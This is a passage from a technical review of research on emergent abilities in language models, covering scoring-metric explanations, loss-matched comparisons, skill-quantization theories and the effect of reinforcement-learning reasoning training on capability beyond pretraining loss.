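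The two sets of scores correlated significantly across tasks. On a group of tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, the tuned models solved only tasks that the originals could solve from examples. Both kinds of model did worse when the researchers replaced informative labels such as "Premise" and "Hypothesis" with "Input 1" and "Input 2". The researchers also trained a model to write its own examples before answering, then gave those examples to the untuned original. They concluded from its performance that instruction tuning carries over to new tasks but adds no fundamentally new abilities.

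This is decent evidence that instruction tuning mostly brings out abilities the model learned in pretraining. It is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the tuned and untuned models have the same knowledge from pretraining. Tasks that need rare knowledge will be hard for both, so their scores will correlate however each model gets to its answer. *Exploring the Relationship between In-Context Learning and Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that examples in a prompt change a model's internal states much as instruction tuning on the same examples does. This finding has the same weakness as Dai and colleagues' comparison with fine-tuning, since two changes that help with the same task will usually have something in common. It would be more informative to remove the function-vector heads, which few-shot tasks depend on, from an instruction-tuned model and see whether its answers to plain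 instructions get worse by as much as its few-shot answers do.

### Ten tokens that must all be right

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that most of the apparent jumps in ability come from the way researchers score the answers. For example, a ten-token answer might count as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p and errors are independent, it gets the answer right with probability p¹⁰.

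| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens on average | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.65 | 3.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Accuracy per token rises by the same amount in each row. The score for whole answers stays near zero through the first half of the table and rises from 0.11 to 0.60 in the last step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a stricter and simpler example, in which a hidden score grows with the logarithm of model size and a test records only whether that score exceeds a threshold. The test result therefore flips from 0 to 1 at a single size.

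Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, and found that performance improved fairly steadily with model size instead of jumping. Using more test questions, they also found that small models that had appeared to score zero did slightly better than chance.

Three-digit addition fits this account surprisingly well. Berti and colleagues put the scores at 1% for the version of GPT-3 with about 6 billion parameters, 8% for 13 billion and 80% for 175 billion. If every answer had three digits and errors were independent, the accuracy per digit would be the cube root of each score, or 22%, 43% and 93%. The first step doubles the parameters and adds 21 points. The second multiplies them by 13 and adds 50. Plotted against the logarithm of size, that is no jump at all. (The calculation is rough. Many of the sums have four digits,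 carrying makes errors depend on one another, and GPT-3's tokens can hold several digits.)

If the jump comes only from the scoring, the slowness of plain gradient steps is no longer evidence against an inner optimiser. But the rise in per-digit accuracy from 22% to 93% still needs explaining, and any mechanism that improves with model size could explain it.

### Jumps that remain

Berti and colleagues raise several objections to this account, including one about what the smoother score measures. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 is wrong by 7,000 but may need only one token changed. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) also treats the dispute as partly about what counts as mastering a task. Someone who needs a sum has no use for an answer with three correct digits out of four, so all-or-nothing scoring may be the right choice even though it creates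 a jump.

Berti and colleagues also object to the test that Schaeffer and colleagues applied to BIG-Bench. The test counts a result as emergent only if the gap between the best and worst scores is more than 100 times the median gap between models adjacent in size. If four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, most people would call that a jump, but the ratio would be only 8.5.

Some abilities also stay abrupt under smoother scores. Wei and colleagues had already found a few, including translation from French to English, transliteration into the phonetic alphabet and questions about the periodic table. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that Schaeffer and colleagues themselves allowed that some discontinuities could be genuine. It also describes abrupt changes in small transformers on several continuous measures at once,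 although measures such as word length and vocabulary do not directly measure useful abilities.

Zhao and colleagues (2026), whose work Berti and colleagues describe, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They trained models of each size 200 to 250 times from random weights on tasks such as counting and addition. Near the size where the ability appeared, the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not. The share of successful runs grew smoothly with size, but a developer who trains one large model sees only one run, which either has the ability or lacks it. In a separate experiment on exam questions, the two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy.

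By contrast, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed thousands of models from a public leaderboard on 12 benchmarks and found no sharp transition in any. Averages over so many different models would blur any jumps that came at different sizes, so this doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues. These results suggest that scoring creates many of the jumps and training creates some. An inner optimiser doesn't obviously explain the jumps that training creates, because two networks with the same design and number of layers have room for the same number of steps, even when only one of them learns to count.

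### The same loss, whatever the size

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, asked whether model size is the right variable to plot abilities against. They pretrained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, for different lengths of time, and tested them on 12 datasets. When a small model trained long enough to reach the same pretraining loss as a large model trained briefly, the two performed about equally well.

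On eight of the datasets, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU and C-Eval, which consist of exam questions in English and Chinese respectively, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause it.

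All four late-appearing abilities came from tests with worked examples in the prompt, but this is weak support for Sheng Lu and colleagues' view, because four of the eight datasets with steady progress also used examples. One of these was RACE, a reading test in almost the same multiple-choice format as MMLU. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to difficulty, which looks right.

This is a problem for the idea that extra layers give large models a better inner optimiser and thereby new abilities. The 6-billion-parameter model presumably had more layers than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, so at the same loss it should still have done better on tasks that reward extra steps. Du and colleagues found no such advantage. Xie and colleagues did see in-context learning improve with depth at equal loss, but the error margins overlapped. A defender could say that a better optimiser also lowers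 the loss, so that matching models by loss matches them by optimiser too. That is possible, but then long training can give a small model the same optimiser, and the number of layers no longer explains the new abilities. The evidence is weaker for the four hard datasets, where it rests on three long training runs, because none of the 28 smaller models in a second experiment scored clearly above chance on them.

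Models with equal loss can differ in ability, and one such case is the best evidence that in-context learning matters for new abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) took models trained mainly on English and trained one version of each further on Basque alone and another on Basque with 20% English. To measure in-context learning separately from knowledge of Basque, they built a test called Copain, whose prompts contain no words. A prompt might show "85, 24, 63: 85" and "29, 47, 79: 79", and the model has to infer that it should pick the largest number.

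The table shows each version's perplexity on Basque text (a form of the loss, so lower is better) and its percentage accuracy on the two kinds of test. The first number is for training with English and the second for training without it.

| Original model | Perplexity | Questions in Basque | Copain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 3.35, 3.58 | 34.1, 28.9 | 43.4, 20.1 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 2.82, 2.79 | 42.5, 35.2 | 47.8, 29.4 |
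| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1.73, 1.82 | 55.8, 54.8 | 42.0, 41.2 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 1.52, 1.48 | 49.4, 46.0 | 50.2, 43.6 |

The 13-billion-parameter Llama predicts Basque slightly better without English but answers questions in Basque much worse. The two Llama 2 models got much worse at both in-context learning and answering questions, while Llama 3.1 kept its in-context learning and its answers hardly changed.

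The order of events supports the same conclusion. In the smaller Llama 2, Copain accuracy fell almost to zero within the first few steps of training on Basque alone, while the gap in accuracy on the Basque questions appeared only after about 3,000 steps. Accuracy on those questions jumped by 8 points between steps 2,000 and 4,000 when the training data included English, but not when it was Basque alone. Including English for just the first tenth of training was enough to protect both Copain accuracy and accuracy on the Basque questions.

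Losing in-context learning can therefore stop an ability from appearing. But the experiment may have removed more than in-context learning, because after 1,000 steps the model's weights had moved 15 times as far without English as with it. The Basque questions also came with worked examples, which don't help a model that can't learn from its prompt. In-context learning alone helped little with Basque. The original 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 44.7% on Copain but only 27.4% on the Basque questions, because it had learned hardly any Basque.

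### Moving the threshold with fine-tuning

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) tried to predict when a larger model would acquire an ability that current models lack. Fine-tuning small models on the task made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. By fitting a curve to this shift, they could estimate where the ability would appear without fine-tuning, though only up to about four times beyond the scale of the models they had. Better training data had a similar effect. Of two versions of OpenLLaMA, an open copy of LLaMA, the one trained on higher-quality data acquired the abilities earlier.

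If a small model can do a task after fine-tuning, it has enough layers to do it. Before fine-tuning, it either could not learn the task from the prompt or had too little training on it. The inner-optimiser hypothesis can easily explain this, since gradient descent on the weights could do what a weak optimiser in the forward pass could not. On a Bayesian account, fine-tuning raised the prior probability of the right task. If the skill was rare in the pretraining data, fine-tuning supplied the missing examples.

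The amount of fine-tuning data could help distinguish these explanations. A model that needs only a few dozen examples probably had the skill already and failed to recognise when to use it, while one that needs many thousands was more likely learning something new. Berti and colleagues note that it is unclear whether fine-tuning unlocks hidden abilities or speeds up their development.

### Explanations that need neither hypothesis

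Larger models may just know more and have more skills stored in their weights. Eric Michaud and colleagues (2023) worked out a version of this in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that knowledge and skills come in separate units, each of which a model either has or lacks, and that training acquires the most useful ones first. Say the k-th most common skill comes up in text with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), and a model has room for a number of skills n that is proportional to its parameters. The loss that remains comes from the skills it hasn't learned. Adding up their frequencies gives a total roughly proportional to

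1/n^α

which falls smoothly as n grows, even though every single skill arrives all at once. If α is 0.1, a model with ten times the parameters has ten times as many skills, yet the avoidable part of its loss is only 21% lower. A small and perfectly predictable improvement in loss can therefore hide a great many new abilities.

Gu and colleagues (2025) derived the same formula in a different way. They mixed invented biographies into web text and found that, when the biographies made up too small a share, a model remembered almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The model learned them once its size or their share passed a threshold. They explain this by supposing that a model uses its limited capacity wherever it reduces the loss most. In their derivation, the rarest fact that a model of size M can learn has a frequency proportional to 1/M^(1+α), as does the last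 skill that fits in Michaud and colleagues' account. If α is 0.1, a model with ten times the parameters can learn facts that are 13 times as rare. The transition appeared in the loss on unseen text as well as in the number of facts recalled, and also occurred on simple reasoning tasks such as calculating a slope.

This explanation doesn't involve the prompt. It is consistent with the experiments of Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, in which only larger models retained rare and complex tasks. Unlike the inner-optimiser explanation, it also predicts that adding more examples of a skill to the training data should make the skill appear in smaller models, without changing how well those models learn from prompts in general.

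In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal (2023) consider how models combine skills. They represent language as a network that links pieces of text to the skills needed to understand them. One piece might require irony, some arithmetic and a little knowledge of cricket. With 1,000 skills there are about 41 billion possible sets of four, so a training text can't contain examples of most of them, and a model that handles them has to combine skills it learned separately. If it applies each skill correctly 80% of the time, it gets all four right 41% of the time, and at 95% it gets them right 81% of the time. The calculation is the same as for the ten tokens, but here it describes the task itself rather than a choice of scoring, because a chain of reasoning with one faulty step usually ends in a wrong answer, however generously it is marked.

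How much models rely on stored knowledge varies by task. Xinyi Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how closely the output probabilities of Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, follow the frequencies of related phrases in their training data. The match was strong on factual questions from TriviaQA and got stronger with model size. On word problems and translation it got weaker with size, so memory poorly explains what larger models gain on those tasks. Chen and colleagues (2024) found that models doing arithmetic build up partial results digit by digit in their internal states, with an important change at around the tenth layer, which suggests a learned procedure rather than memory. A model can run such a procedure without examples in the prompt.

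Some abilities necessarily depend on the prompt. In Pan and colleagues' tests, large models learned labels that an experimenter had just assigned at random, so they could not have learned them in pretraining. Another such ability is recognising abstract patterns, such as telling ABA sequences from ABB sequences when the symbols are new. Yang and colleagues (2025) traced this ability to a chain of attention heads that turn tokens into abstract variables, continue the pattern and translate the result back into tokens. They found the chain in models from three families, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. Four versions of GPT-2, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, had no robust heads for the first step and did badly on the task. But GPT-2 is also much older and was trained on far less data, so size may not be the reason.

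The heads that continue the pattern are largely the same ones that produce function vectors, with a correlation of 0.86, while the correlation with ordinary induction heads is only 0.11. This is the closest the evidence comes to a mechanism of in-context learning that larger models have and smaller ones lack. The mechanism looks up and continues a pattern over variables, and its description includes nothing like a temporary model whose error shrinks from layer to layer.

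### Abilities from reasoning training

Most of this research concerns models whose abilities came from pretraining, with or without instruction tuning. Since late 2024, a large share of new ability has come from reinforcement learning. The model tries problems in mathematics, coding and other fields, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Models trained this way write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

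In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of their own models, which makes it possible to see roughly how much each stage of training contributed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning at all. Lorica (2026) gives the clearest example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

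*预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Kaplan's post, gives more of the figures. The loss was between 0.902 and 0.904 for GPT-4o, o1 and o3. GPT-4.5, a larger model without the reasoning training, had a lower loss of 0.876 and an index of only 137. Du and colleagues' rule that models with equal loss have equal ability therefore fails once models are trained with reinforcement learning. They had tested the rule only on models with no training after pretraining, so these figures limit their result but don't refute it.

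The same pattern holds over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of text and changed how its models split text into tokens during that period.

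It is also difficult to say which part of the new approach sped up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, but reinforcement learning, written reasoning and the amount of computation per answer all increased within the same few months. One of its four measures, which allows models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. In the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. This is what one would expect if each company sped up when it adopted large-scale reasoning training.

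An inner optimiser that grows with the model can't explain a gain of 22 points between two models with the same pretraining loss. It might still contribute, since long written reasoning could let an optimiser take more steps, and reinforcement learning might have taught the model to use them well. But then the gain would come from the training and the length of the reasoning, not from scale. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, so it could have improved in-context learning within a single pass, which the pretraining loss wouldn't reflect. One could test this by giving the same model few-shot tasks before and after reinforcement learning and requiring an immediate answer both times.

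Pretraining has since become important again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models for the evaluation organisation METR. The models' loss on OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Broader measures of capability show no matching acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they turn extra output tokens into better results. The loss on a fixed text doesn't measure that skill.

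In Olsson and colleagues' comparison, the larger models' lead came mostly from the first few tokens of a text. It would help to know whether the same is true of the recent improvement, which an average over all tokens can't show. If the newer models are ahead mainly on late tokens, they are making better use of context, possibly because of a stronger inner optimiser. If they are already ahead at the start of a text, the lead comes from what they have stored in their weights.
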